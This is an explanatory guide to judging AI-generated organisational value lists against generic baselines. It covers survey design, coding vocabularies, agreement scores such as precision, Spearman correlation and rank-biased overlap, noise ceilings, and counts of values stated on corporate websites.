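# Generic-list baselines for judging AI-generated organisational values

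## Why a list that employees accept may still say nothing about their organisation

A value set is a list of values that someone attributes to an organisation, such as integrity, teamwork and innovation, sometimes with ranks, weights or definitions. Companies publish value sets on their websites. Committees and consultants draft them, and now language models do too. A generated list is a value set that a model has written for one organisation. The obvious way to check it is to ask people who work there whether it looks right.

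Employees almost anywhere would agree with integrity, teamwork and innovation, so their agreement may reveal nothing specific about their organisation. To test for this, evaluators can build a generic baseline, which is a list of values chosen without any information specific to the organisation, such as the values that companies name most often. They then put it through the same check as the AI-generated list. If the baseline does just as well, the check gives no evidence that the generated list captures anything specific to this organisation.

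### Why firms want a value set for an AI system

A firm that deploys a language model can write a set of values into the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before any user's question. It can also give the values to a separate model that marks whether each of the first model's answers upholds them.

Official guidance encourages firms to have such a list. NIST, the US standards agency, has a framework for managing AI risk that connects the design of AI systems to "organizational values and principles". The companion playbook, NIST's *Govern*, suggests that organisations document how far a model's outputs are consistent with their values, which a firm cannot do if it has not written those values down. (NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards.) Consultancies have noticed the demand. BCG's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity, Not Just Instructions*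 (2026) advises companies to translate their values into rules of behaviour. For example, an agent for a firm that values empathy might have to acknowledge a customer's feelings before trying to solve the problem.

Written policies state what a chatbot may and may not provide, but even explicit rules are hard for models to follow in combination. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on requests that each involved several policies of one company, across 30 simulated companies, and found errors in 33.1% of cases. Such a compliance check at least uses the company's own rules, whereas the reliability of a check against a value set depends on whether the values are actually the company's own.

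Organisations differ in what they prioritise. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, estimated how heavily an organisation's past decisions weighted each feature of a case, then used cosine similarity to compare those weights with those of language models deciding the same cases (1 means the weights match in proportion, 0 means they are unrelated). On 1,000 fair-trial rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, ten models with no guidance scored between −0.21 and 0.84. On German consumer-credit decisions, five models scored between −0.25 and 0.06. Spelling out the court's weights brought some of the worst-matched models much closer to the court, but spelling out the lender's weights left every model far from the lender. This evidence is indirect because it concerns decision weights in two institutions, not value words. Still, a court and a bank could both endorse "fairness"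 and "integrity", and a model given only those words would learn nothing about how the two institutions differ.

### How GPT-4 produced the PROTECT values

Three Microsoft researchers in India built PROTECT, a list of 21 organisational values, as a basis for training and testing models on workplace compliance (Mittal, Nagaralu and Dandapat, 2025). They used GPT-4 to write the values, giving it input from several sources.

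They began with existing value systems: Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, Milton Rokeach's value survey, and the categories in two AI-safety datasets, BeaverTails and SafetyBench. They gave GPT-4 each system separately and got back a workplace version with a name and definition for every value. They then gave it, in a single prompt, the configurable policy settings in Purview, Microsoft's data-governance product, and asked for the values those settings imply. Finally, they queried GPT-4 without any base values, relying on what it already associated with the subject. The appendix includes the prompts for the value systems and the policy settings, but not for this last run.

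The pooled output contained many near-duplicates because the prompts had asked for every important value "even if they are similar to each other". To merge them, the researchers converted each definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and measured the cosine distance between every pair. They then grouped the definitions with Ward's method, which starts with each definition in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. They chose the number of clusters using the silhouette score, which compares a definition's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one, and the gap statistic, which compares the tightness of the clusters with that of reference data. Both measures indicated 21 clusters. GPT-4 then wrote one name and one combined definition for each cluster, based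 on the definitions in it.

Six of the resulting 21 values concern rules and information: compliance, privacy, confidentiality, transparency, accountability and integrity. Another six concern dealings with colleagues: teamwork, communication, respect, empathy, calmness and leadership. The rest describe how someone works: diligence, reliability, competence, resourcefulness, proactivity, innovation, resilience, flexibility and adaptability. Several definitions emphasise security, reflecting the prompts' focus on security compliance; leadership, for instance, includes driving "adherence to security protocols". No step drew on a particular organisation's employees, history or internal documents. The Purview settings come closest, but the prompt describes them as the parameters for creating "any organizational policy". Clustering could not add information about a particular organisation, because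 it only groups values that have already been generated.

To validate the list, Mittal and colleagues surveyed people in managerial and leadership roles. Of the respondents, 93% said all the values were important, 93% said the set was complete, and 86% found no redundancy in it. Some suggested merging adaptability with flexibility, or distinguishing privacy more clearly from confidentiality. Other feedback was that empathy was unnecessary and that gratitude and "Organizational Vision and Purpose" were missing. All respondents were at least "mostly confident" that the taxonomy was accurate.

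The text does not give the number of respondents. The sample may have been very small, since 13 and 12 people out of 14 round to 93% and 86%, though larger groups also fit these figures. But a larger sample would not have changed what the questions could detect.

### What score comes free

A null model is a baseline deliberately built without knowledge of the thing being described. An evaluator puts it through the same test as the candidate to learn what a candidate would score without that knowledge. Only the part of the candidate's score above that level counts in its favour.

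Suppose that employees name ten values when someone asks what their organisation cares about, and that a generated list of ten contains seven of them. Seven out of ten is an agreement score, a number for how closely a value set matches what employees report, and it sounds respectable. Now suppose that the ten most common corporate values contain six of the same ten. The generated list's margin over the generic baseline is one value. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the whole idea.)

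Respondents to the PROTECT survey did not rate a rival generic list, so we can't tell how much of the 93% such a list would also have received. It would probably have received most of it, because PROTECT is itself a generic list, built without information about any respondent's employer, and it passed. Another list of sensible workplace virtues would probably do well on the same three questions. Few managers will call diligence or respect unimportant, careful editing can remove redundancy, and a long list can seem complete.

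The completeness question looks especially weak. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, the values that companies most often state officially are integrity (65% of companies), collaboration (53%), customer focus (48%) and respect (35%). PROTECT includes three of these, if teamwork counts as collaboration, but omits customer focus. The omission is defensible for a taxonomy about security compliance, yet 93% of the managers called the list complete even though it lacks a value that nearly half of those companies state.

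A model can also score high on a compliance check without being told which values to follow. *VIAS* (Mittal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models on workplace dilemmas tagged with the relevant PROTECT values. When the system prompt was neutral and named no values, a judge model still found that the answers complied with the values of integrity, respect and compliance in more than 92% of the scenarios tagged with each. A firm that added "integrity" to its instructions and then measured 93% would therefore have gained almost nothing from the addition. For innovation, the figure under the neutral prompt was between 33% and 39%, which left plenty of room for an instruction to make a difference.

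### An old demonstration from psychology

Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to validate personality tests by asking people whether the results fitted. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes a nightclub graphologist who cited clients' confirmation of the readings as proof that handwriting analysis was scientific. Forer replied that a psychologist could get the same degree of confirmation for a reading made blindfolded, which is effectively a null model.

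Forer then tried it on an introductory psychology class. The 39 students filled in a questionnaire about their interests, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", taken largely from a newsstand astrology book. On a scale from zero to five, 34 of the 39 students gave the sketch a four or a five for revealing their basic characteristics, and on average they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. Psychologists now call this the Barnum effect. Management experience apparently doesn't prevent it. *The Barnum Effect*, a Cal State Fullerton teaching page, cites a 1958 paper by Stagner for the finding that it works on personnel managers.

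The parallel with PROTECT is imperfect, because Forer deceived the students into thinking that the sketch was theirs alone, and nothing suggests that the PROTECT managers were similarly misled. Most of the statements were probably true of most of the students, which is why Forer called such statements universally valid and held that a person's confirmation of them is useless as evidence for the test. On Forer's account, people differ less in which traits they have than in how strong each trait is relative to their other traits and to other people. If organisations are similar in this respect, a bare list of value names omits most of what distinguishes them, and ranks or weights may supply the missing information.

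### Acceptable, accurate, specific

Three claims about a value set are easy to run together, and each needs its own evidence.

A list is acceptable if employees do not object to it. Researchers can establish this just by showing employees the list and asking them, which is roughly what the PROTECT survey did with managers. But employees may accept a value because they think it is admirable, or because they think firms in general ought to hold it, regardless of what happens in their own office.

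A list is accurate if it matches what employees say their organisation values, but their reports must be gathered independently of the list. A manager may accept "innovation" on a list but talk about caution and hitting the quarterly numbers when asked, without prompting, what the firm rewards.

The strongest claim is that a list is organisation-specific. This requires the list to match the organisation's employees better than a generic baseline does, and better than it matches employees of other organisations. An accurate list can fail this test. If staff at every hospital in a region report that their employer values patient safety, then "patient safety" accurately describes each hospital but does not distinguish it from the others.

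Employees can accept a list of values without recognising it as their own organisation's. In 2015 the Financial Times columnist Lucy Kellaway, in *No real worth in all those corporate value statements*, described a parlour game with managers from 24 well-known companies. She read out each company's published values and asked the managers to raise a hand when they heard their own. Five got it right, and the other 19 confidently claimed another firm's values. If every manager had picked one of the 24 lists at random, about one would have been right on average, so five is better than guessing. But three of the five had sat on the committees that drafted the values, and without them the score is two out of 21. The game is a strong illustration of how interchangeable acceptable lists can be, but it was a columnist's stunt, and it tested memory for official statements, which may differ from what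 a company values in practice.

### When a general list becomes one organisation's own

None of this shows that PROTECT failed at its task. The printed prompts end with a request for GPT-4 to produce a general taxonomy "that can be applied to any organization". Being generic was an aim, and a sensible one for a shared dataset on which different research groups can compare models. The survey results support the modest conclusion that managers find the list reasonable.

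The problem begins when someone presents a generic list as the values of one organisation, and the wording of the research makes this easy to do. The PROTECT paper describes its mix of sources as a way to capture "organization specific context", which most naturally means the context of organisations as opposed to private life, but a hurried reader could take it to mean the context of a particular firm. *VIAS* contrasts organisational taxonomies with general human-value taxonomies, which it calls "not tailored to any single organization", but PROTECT is not tailored to one either. The PROTECT paper's ethics section is more careful and says that the 21 values encode a single English-language, corporate view of appropriate conduct. A company that pasted them into its chatbot's instructions as "our values" would be adopting that view, perhaps without noticing, and a survey of its managers would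 probably not reveal the substitution.

### The order of the work

To test whether a generated list is specific, the evaluator should first collect employee reports from ratings, rankings, open questions or reviews. This should happen before employees see the list, because people readily recognise themselves in a description once they have read it, as Forer's students did.

The generated list is then compared with three generic baselines. The most-frequent list contains the values that occur most often across many organisations. The industry-average list draws on other organisations in the same industry, which makes it harder to beat. The third baseline comes from the no-name prompt, which is the prompt behind the generated list with the organisation's name and all particulars removed. It shows what the model would have written anyway. It is best to fix all three before computing any scores,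 so that nobody can choose a weak baseline afterwards.

The evaluator then scores the generated list and every baseline against the same employee reports, using the same rule. Part of any agreement will concern values that employees nearly everywhere report, so the evaluator subtracts that part to see how much distinctive agreement remains. Finally, the evaluator judges whether the margin is large enough to be meaningful, since a different sample of employees or a second run of the same prompt would produce somewhat different scores.

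## Collecting employee reports and choosing an agreement score

Yes-or-no endorsement of each value is the easiest employee report to collect but the least useful for judging specificity, because respondents can endorse one value without giving up another. For example, a shipyard's staff might put safety ahead of speed, while a courier firm's staff do the reverse. If 95% of each workforce ticks both boxes, the two firms look identical, and any list of values fits both equally well. Other formats make employees choose between values, with varying strictness.

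### Ratings, card sorts and open questions

Ratings let an employee who would tick both safety and speed give one a five and the other a three. But some people give nearly everything a four or a five, and *Extracting organizational culture from text* (2024), which introduces a dictionary for measuring culture in documents, lists response styles and social desirability among the biases of self-report surveys. If one firm's staff tend to give higher marks, their averages rise on every value, and the evaluator learns nothing from that rise about what the firm puts first.

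Forced sorting takes that freedom away. The Organizational Culture Profile, which O'Reilly, Chatman and Caldwell published in 1991, appears in NIOSH's *Organizational Culture Profile Item Set*, a catalogue entry from the US workplace-safety institute, as a card sort with 54 items. Each card carries a short phrase, such as "fairness" or "being innovative". The respondent sorts the cards into nine piles, from most to least characteristic of the organisation, and the instructions fix the size of the piles at 2, 4, 6, 9, 12, 9, 6, 4 and 2. Only two cards can go at the top, so integrity gets there only by pushing something else out. Every completed sort also has the same average and the same spread, which means that a generous respondent can't inflate anything. (Averages of these sorts across many firms can themselves serve as a generic baseline.)

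The sort takes longer than a tick-box survey, although Cable and Judge published a shorter, 40-item version in 1997. It cannot show that an organisation is weak on everything, and a firm whose staff place integrity third may still be less honest than one whose staff place it twentieth. It also limits employees to the values on the cards.

An open question lets employees bring up values that a preset list may leave out, such as frugality or deference to the founder. The evaluator might ask each person to name five things that the organisation puts first when they conflict with something else. But people name whatever is on their minds. Nurses may omit patient safety because they take it for granted, and a recent quarrel about overtime could push fairness up the list. The evaluator should ask everyone for the same number of values and count each value only once per person, so that the most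 talkative respondents don't dominate.

In every format, the question must be about what is typical of the organisation, not what the respondent would like. "Do we value work-life balance?" could be taken either way, and a junior lawyer who wants evenings off might say yes at a firm that offers none. The Organizational Culture Profile uses one sort for the organisation as it is and another for what a person would want, so that researchers can measure fit by comparing them. Only the description of the organisation matters here. A question such as "What do people here actually get rewarded for?" makes respondents less likely to answer with what they wish were true.

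### Employee reviews, and why frequent mention can be bad news

An evaluator can use reviews from job sites instead of surveying employees. In *Measuring Culture in Leading Companies*, Sull, Sull and Chamberlain (2019) describe building the Culture 500, an online tool for comparing corporate cultures, from 1.2 million reviews on the job site Glassdoor. They used only reviews by people based in the United States, covering 531 organisations with a median of 1,221 reviews each. The tool reports on nine values: agility, collaboration, customer, diversity, execution, innovation, integrity, performance and respect.

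For each value, the tool gives incidence, the percentage of a company's reviews that mention the value, and sentiment, which reflects how often reviewers discuss it in positive terms. An evaluator needs both because incidence counts complaints as well as praise. In the two years before regulators fined Wells Fargo in 2016 for opening accounts without customers' permission, its employees mentioned integrity, honesty and ethics 1.8 times as often as employees of comparable financial firms, but were only 48% as likely to do so in positive terms. On incidence alone, integrity would look like one of the bank's distinguishing values. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.86, so favourable mentions were slightly rarer than at its competitors, while complaints were far more common. An employee list drawn from reviews should therefore rank values by favourable mentions, or at least record complaints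 separately.

Reviewers are also a self-selected group. The average company's reviews amount to about 4% of its workforce, and Sull and colleagues point out that political polls reach a much smaller share of voters. But pollsters choose whom to ask, so the comparison makes the reviews look more representative than they are. The researchers cite a study of 25 review platforms in which 21 had a larger share of extreme ratings than Glassdoor, and they dropped 47 company-months in which both the number of reviews and the ratings jumped suspiciously. One of the three researchers, Andrew Chamberlain, was Glassdoor's chief economist. None of this shows that people who write reviews see the organisation the same way as people who don't. The method also needs a large employer, because only 41% of reviews touch on any of the nine values, and a firm with 30 reviews would have about a dozen relevant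 ones.

### Mapping different words to one vocabulary

Nearly 80,000 Glassdoor reviewers discussed integrity, but fewer than 5,000 used the word. The others wrote about ethics or deceit, "shady" managers, or people who cut corners. A search for the word itself would have missed more than nine in ten of these reviewers. Comparing two lists of values word for word has the same problem. If employees name teamwork, customer focus and speed, and the generated list has collaboration, client-centricity and agility, a literal comparison finds no overlap, even though a reader would probably call the lists a perfect match.

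Before scoring, the evaluator translates everything into one vocabulary, with a definition and some common synonyms for each entry. MIT Sloan Management Review's *About the Culture 500* offers a ready-made example. It defines "customer" as employees putting customers at the centre of what they do, and lists "deliver for clients" among the alternative wordings. The evaluator pools the terms from the generated list, the generic baselines and the employee reports, removes any sign of where each came from, and shuffles them. At least two coders then independently assign each term to an entry or to "none of these". The evaluator restores the source labels and computes scores only after the coders have settled their disagreements and the coding is frozen.

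The blinding is imperfect because coders can tell that a phrase like "They sweep problems under the rug" comes from an employee. But they can't tell whether "customer focus" came from the generated list or from a baseline. Knowing that could lead a coder who hopes for a particular result to bias the score.

Context helps coders interpret a term. For *Extracting organizational culture from text*, 11 consultants mapped 3,442 words and phrases to the poles of six culture dimensions, and saw each one with the eight words before and after it. Sull and colleagues found that "shopper" means a customer at most companies but a worker at the delivery firm Instacart. If a generated list includes definitions, coders should see those too, because "ownership" means accountability at one firm and employee shares at another.

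The vocabulary can also be too coarse. Two lists of five values drawn at random from the same vocabulary will share 2.8 values on average (5 × 5 / 9) if it has nine entries, like the Culture 500's, but only 0.4 if it has 64, the number of distinct values that Sull and colleagues found on at least 1% of some 600 company websites. Merging respect, empathy and inclusion into "people" makes every list look more accurate, including the generic ones, and erases distinctions that an organisation-specific list might have got right. It is best to settle the vocabulary before seeing any list and to repeat the scoring with a finer or coarser version.

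People who read the same employee review often disagree about which culture it describes. In *CultureBERT*, Koch and Pasch (2023) had three people independently read 2,000 reviews and pick the dominant one of four culture types, roughly family-like, inventive, competitive and rule-bound. All three agreed on 934 reviews, two agreed on 890, and each chose a different type on 176. On average, any two coders agreed about 62% of the time. The coders agreed more often when they judged one type at a time and marked whether the review supported it, contradicted it or did neither. For the inventive type, all three agreed on 1,525 reviews, though some of that agreement may come from reviews that were clearly unrelated to it.

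Automatic word lists vary a lot in quality. Koch and Pasch built one from textbook descriptions and a synonym database, and it matched the human labels 17 to 30 percentage points less often than language models they had trained on labelled reviews. Sull and colleagues spent three years on a dictionary of over 20,000 terms. They read at least 20 reviews containing each candidate term, kept it if it fitted the topic at least 90% of the time, and refined or dropped the rest. In a test on 14 topics, predictions from their hand-picked terms reached an average F-score of 0.92 (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect), and 0.86 in an industry they had not used for development. These figures measure agreement with human coders about the topic of a passage, not whether the resulting scores capture a company's culture. *Extracting organizational culture from text* notes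 that nobody had published objective evidence of validation for the Culture 500 instrument.

### When a language model does the coding

A language model can code thousands of comments in an afternoon, but the choice of model affects the result. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) gave seven models from different companies the same 1,946 transcripts of executives answering analysts' questions. The models used identical definitions, scales and instructions to score each transcript on thirteen measures, including corporate culture and five of its components. The researchers then correlated the models' rankings of the transcripts.

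The average correlation between two models was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment, 0.76 for innovation, 0.49 for corporate culture overall, 0.41 for respect and 0.32 for integrity. Only 30% of the variation in culture scores reflected differences between transcripts that the models agreed on. Another 36% arose because some models gave higher scores overall, and the remaining 34% because the models' scores differed on particular transcripts. For integrity, the differences the models agreed on made up 13% of the variation.

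Sometimes the models picked out the same passage but classified it differently. When Best Buy's managers discussed import tariffs, one model cited the tariffs and scored the call 0.75 for political risk, while another mentioned them and scored it zero. Written definitions can settle some of these borderline cases in advance, but not reliably. The lowest agreement, 0.23, was on a measure with an explicit counting rule, partly because the models were bad at counting words. Keeping only high-confidence scores lowered the average correlation to 0.48.

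Boustanifar and Mansouri also compared the models' written justifications, and the results illustrate the synonym problem. The average similarity was 0.62 when measured with embeddings, which compare meaning, but 0.18 when measured by shared words.

These results come from executives' speech, and matching a short phrase to a vocabulary is probably easier than scoring a long transcript for integrity. Newer models may also do better. When the researchers re-scored 250 transcripts with September 2026 models from OpenAI and Google, agreement rose from 0.37 to 0.61 on the counting measure and from 0.68 to 0.73 on management clarity. They did not repeat the culture measures, so it is unclear how closely the newer models agree on integrity or respect.

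Evidence from employees' own comments supports the same conclusion. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges*, Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues at Amazon (2025) had a model summarise over 13,000 survey comments as themes. People and five models then rated how well each theme's name, description and sample quotation fitted together. Models gave the same rating as people 76% to 79% of the time, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa between models and people was 0.34 to 0.44. For the model with 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.41, chance alone would have produced about 64% agreement. Two of the models agreed with each other far more closely than either agreed with people, with a kappa of 0.70.

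That last result is a reason not to let the model that wrote the generated list also decide which employee comments match it, since it could bring the same quirks to both tasks. It is sensible to use several models from different companies and check a random sample by hand. Averaging helps with rankings. Boustanifar and Mansouri estimate that the average of their seven models had a reliability of 0.86 for ranking transcripts on culture and 0.75 for the absolute level of the scores. For integrity, the figures were 0.76 and 0.51. An evaluator who uses model-coded reports should therefore trust the order of the values more than their exact scores.

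### Four agreement scores

Once the employees' answers and the generated list use the same vocabulary, the evaluator can compute an agreement score. The following example compares the five most frequent employee answers at an invented firm, in order, with a generated list.

| Rank | Employees | Generated list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | teamwork | customer focus |
| 2 | customer focus | integrity |
| 3 | speed | speed |
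| 4 | frugality | teamwork |
| 5 | safety | innovation |

Precision at k is the share of the list's first k values that appear anywhere among the employees' values. Three of the five generated values appear there (customer focus, speed and teamwork), so precision at 5 is 3/5, or 0.60. Precision at 3 is 2/3. This is the easiest score to explain to a client, and it suits open nominations, where the evaluator knows which values employees name but may not trust the exact order.

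Jaccard overlap divides the number of values the two lists share by the number of distinct values across both lists. Here the lists share three values and contain seven distinct ones, which gives 3/7, or 0.43. The measure suits unordered sets and treats both lists alike. When both lists have the same length, Jaccard overlap and precision over the full list always rank competing lists in the same order, so reporting both adds no independent evidence.

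Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same items agree. Suppose the model had ranked the employees' own five values as customer focus, teamwork, speed, safety, frugality. Four values are one place off and one is in the right place. Spearman's formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference in rank for each value and n is the number of values. The squared differences add up to 4, so the score is 1 − 24/120, or 0.80. A score of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed order.

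Rank correlation suits ratings and card sorts, where employees have judged every value in the vocabulary, but the model must rank every value too. Applying it only to the values that two short lists share would ignore every value that appears on just one list. Card sorts also contain many ties, and tied values should each receive the average of the ranks they occupy.

Carlier, Karch and colleagues (2024), in *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads*, advise against the ordinary Pearson correlation, which many researchers would use instead of Spearman's. They tried 88 similarity measures on five data sets, kept 43 that were distinct and usable, and grouped those that behaved alike. Pearson's correlation fell into different groups in different data sets, whereas Spearman's behaved consistently. Their advice comes from a different setting, since their data were emotion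 ratings from couples and students, but a few extreme ratings can distort a comparison of values in the same way. They also suggest checking a conclusion with two very different measures, such as Spearman's correlation and the average distance between scores. Spearman's reflects only the pattern of high and low scores, while the average distance also reflects their level and spread. That check makes sense only if the model and the employees used the same rating scale.

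Rank-biased overlap compares ordered lists whose members differ, like the two in the table. It calculates the share of values in common among the first one, the first two, the first three and so on, then averages these shares with weights that are multiplied by a constant p, less than 1, at each step. In the example, the shares are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5. With p at 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66, and dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights gives 0.47. The original measure is for lists of indefinite length, so a list that stops at five needs this division. If the model's list had instead been teamwork, customer focus, speed, integrity and innovation, rank-biased overlap would rise to 0.89 because the top three would match exactly, while precision at 5 would still be 0.60. A smaller p puts more weight on the top of the list. The evaluator should choose p in advance,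 since trying several settings and reporting the most flattering result would inflate the score.

All the lists compared must have the same length, because longer lists match more values by chance. If employees' ten values all belong to the 64-entry vocabulary, a random list of ten values from it would contain 1.6 of them on average, and a random list of 21, the length of PROTECT, would contain 3.3. Precision instead favours short lists. In the example above, a list containing only teamwork and customer focus would score 100%. Length should be counted after coding. If "adaptability" and "flexibility" both map to agility, they count as one value, and the next value on the list moves up. Asking the model for a ranked list of 15 usually provides enough entries to keep the first ten distinct values.

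### The noise ceiling

Employees disagree with one another, and a different sample would give somewhat different reports, so even a list that described the organisation perfectly would score below 1. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement score possible given the reports' limited reliability, and a score of 0.65 is hard to interpret without it.

To estimate how reproducible the employee reports are, the evaluator randomly splits the employees into two halves, keeping each person's answers together, and averages the ratings of each value within each half. The correlation between the two sets of averages is the estimate. Because a single split may give a high correlation by chance, it is better to repeat this a few hundred times and take the mean.

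Each half contains only half the people, so this correlation understates the reliability of the full sample. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this by estimating the full sample's reliability as 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves. A correlation of 0.60 gives a reliability of 1.20/1.60, or 0.75. The ceiling for a generated list is the square root of this figure, about 0.87, because only the employee side of the comparison contains sampling noise. A list that scores 0.65 has therefore reached about three quarters of the ceiling.

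The ceiling on the agreement score depends on how many people in this organisation answered and how much they agreed, so a published reliability figure can't replace it. For example, NIOSH gives an overall coefficient alpha of 0.88 for the Organizational Culture Profile, but alpha measures how consistent the answers are across the profile's items.

Spearman-Brown works for correlations (approximately, for rank correlations) but not for precision or Jaccard overlap. With those scores, the evaluator can make a top-ten list from each half of the employees and count how many values the two lists share. If they share seven, a generated list that also matches seven of the ten values in one half's list agrees with that half as well as the other half does. This comparison is fair as long as both counts use a list from half the employees as the reference.

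### How much organisations differ at all

Two halves of a workforce can agree for a reason unrelated to their employer, since people nearly everywhere may put integrity near the top. The noise ceiling limits accuracy, but specificity is limited by how much employee reports differ between organisations.

The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in individual answers that comes from differences between organisations. It is 0 when colleagues' answers are no more alike than those of people at different organisations, and 1 when everyone within an organisation gives the same answer but organisations differ. An evaluator can compute it separately for each organisational value, but needs answers to the same questions from several organisations.

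The best-known evidence comes from a 1980s study in which the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's institute compared 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands. According to *The organizational culture project*, a page on Hofstede's website, the study found six dimensions of "practices, not values", including tight or loose control and a focus on process or on results. BBVA OpenMind's *The concept of culture* summarises this study and Hofstede's earlier work across countries as showing that nations differ mostly in values, and organisations mostly in more superficial practices, such as symbols and rituals.

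In this research, "values" means what people themselves hold dear, close to "what I would like", while "practices" is closer to "what is typical here". So the finding does not rule out organisation-specific value sets, but it suggests that an evaluator who asks about personal ideals will find little that is specific to the organisation for a tailored list to match. *How much does national culture constrain organizational culture* disputes the view that a country's culture leaves its organisations little room to differ. It cites a 2005 re-analysis of Hofstede's data by Gerhart and Fang, in which country explained only a small percentage of the variation in individuals' values. A small effect of country leaves more room for organisations to differ, although the remaining variation also includes differences between colleagues.

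An evaluator can detect differences between organisations even if they account for only a small share of the variation, because averaging over many employees cancels much of the individual variation. For an illustrative intraclass correlation of 0.10, the general form of the Spearman-Brown formula implies that averages over 36 employees per organisation have a reliability of 0.80. If the correlation is instead 0.02, the same reliability takes 196 employees. Large firms can supply that many respondents, but a 50-person company cannot, and its average will be too noisy to show reliably how it differs from other organisations on that value.

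Rankings can make small differences between companies look large. MIT Sloan Management Review writes that values "vary drastically across companies and industries", but the Culture 500's charts show standard deviations from the average, or percentiles. Both scales spread companies out even when their raw scores are close, so an evaluator needs the raw percentages to judge specificity.

The evaluator can also check the scale of the agreement score directly by comparing correlations within and between hospitals. Suppose that two halves of one hospital's staff correlate at 0.85, and that half of its staff and half of another hospital's correlate at 0.80. Agreement is then about 0.05 higher within the hospital than between the two, and subtracting the shared profile from both sides helps isolate that difference. If the two correlations are equal, no value set can show a reliable advantage for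 its own hospital on these reports, however well the model wrote it. The evaluator would then do better to change the question or the format before concluding that the list is at fault.

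## Building the list of most frequent values

The simplest generic baseline is a list of the most frequent values, which an evaluator can build by counting the values that firms state officially or that employees report. Official statements are easier to collect because most large firms publish them, so the procedure is easier to introduce with them. But the generated list has to match employee reports, and a baseline built from employee reports at other organisations is usually harder to beat.

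### From company websites to a ranked list

The evaluator should first choose firms from many industries that share little with the organisation under evaluation beyond country and rough size, because a list built from more similar firms would already contain information about it. A few hundred firms are enough. If 35% of 100 firms name respect as a value, the standard error is about 4.8 percentage points, and with 500 firms it falls to 2.1.

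Some firms publish no values, and the evaluator must decide whether to include them when calculating percentages. For *The Value of Corporate Values*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2011) read the websites of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. They found stated values on 85% of the sites and innovation on 80%, so about 94% of the companies that stated any values included innovation. The choice doesn't change the order of the values, but it does change the number of matches expected from the baseline.

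Coders then translate each firm's wording into the vocabulary that the evaluator uses for the employee reports. Firms often put several values in one line. JP Morgan Chase's principles include "a commitment to integrity, fairness, and responsibility", which researchers in MIT Sloan Management Review counted as three values. The most common number of stated values in their sample was five, but the average was seven after they split such phrases. One organisation in ten published two or more sets of values under different names, so the coders need a rule for combining them.

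Two people should independently code at least part of the sample. In *ASX100 Business Values Review*, Barter, Fleming and colleagues (2024) did this for 10% of their 102 large Australian companies and reached a kappa of 0.93. Coders agree much less about employee reviews than about company statements, presumably because the statements usually name the value outright.

If language models do the coding, the same models should code every firm. Boustanifar and Mansouri found that the level of model scores is less reliable than their order, and a frequency count depends on the level. For example, a model that finds integrity in nearly every statement will push integrity up the list.

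Each firm gets one vote per value, however often its website repeats the word. This gives firms with long lists more votes. Quicken Loans named 19 elements of its culture and Charles Schwab named four, both including innovation. The MIT Sloan researchers measured a company's emphasis on each value by dividing one by the length of its list, which gave innovation a weight of 25% at Schwab and 5% at Quicken Loans. Equal votes are a better default for the baseline because they make its expected number of matches easy to calculate, but the weighted count is a useful check.

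The evaluator leaves the firm under evaluation out of the count, because including it would give the baseline a little information about that firm, which a null model must not have. The exclusion has little effect in a large pool. If 325 of 500 firms name integrity, removing one of them lowers the share from 65.0% to 64.9%. In a pool of ten where five firms name a value, removing one of those five lowers the share from 50% to 44%. An evaluator who judges 20 firms therefore makes 20 leave-one-out lists, each from all the other firms in the pool. The evaluator should also exclude the firm's parent company and subsidiaries, since they may share a single statement.

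The last step is to cut the list of frequent values to the length of the generated list, counted after coding, and to settle any ties by a rule fixed beforehand. For *Values Most Valued* (2022), H/Advisors, a network of communications consultancies, read the annual reports of 455 large listed companies in 19 markets. Respect and responsibility tied for fourth place, with 93 companies each. An evaluator who needed a list of four and chose between them after seeing the employee reports could give the baseline an extra match or deny it one. Choosing alphabetically or at random would prevent this, but it is better to score both possible lists and average the results.

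Leaving a firm out can also break a tie against the value that the firm holds. If the firm under evaluation names respect but not responsibility, removing its vote drops respect to 92, so responsibility takes fourth place and respect falls off the baseline list. The reverse happens for a firm that names only responsibility. Treating values within one vote of each other as tied avoids the problem.

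### Why published counts disagree

An evaluator could also start from one of several published counts. Rudin (2016), in *Do Corporate Values Matter?*, reports a count covering 150 multinational corporations by Edward Conlon of the University of Notre Dame. Dominick, Iordanoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Espoused Values of the “Fortune 100 Best Companies to Work For”*, coded the statements of 62 companies that were on that list every year from 2014 to 2018. Oxford University's *The most prominent UK business values do not include humility or gratitude* reports a British survey of 221 companies, mostly from the FTSE 350 share index.

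| Count | Firms | Vocabulary | Most frequent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiso and colleagues | S&P 500, 2011 | 9 categories | innovation 80%, integrity 70%, respect 70%, quality 60%, teamwork 50% |
| Rudin | 150 multinationals, published 2016 | words and phrases | integrity 74%, customers 41%, respect for all 39%, teamwork 33%, respect for employees 30% |
| MIT Sloan Management Review | over 500 large organisations, published 2020 | 62 values | integrity 65%, collaboration 53%, customer focus 48%, respect 35% |
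| Dominick and colleagues | 62 "best companies", 2014–2018 | 24 values | excellence 82%, client-driven 77%, integrity 76%, teamwork 74%, professionalism 69% |
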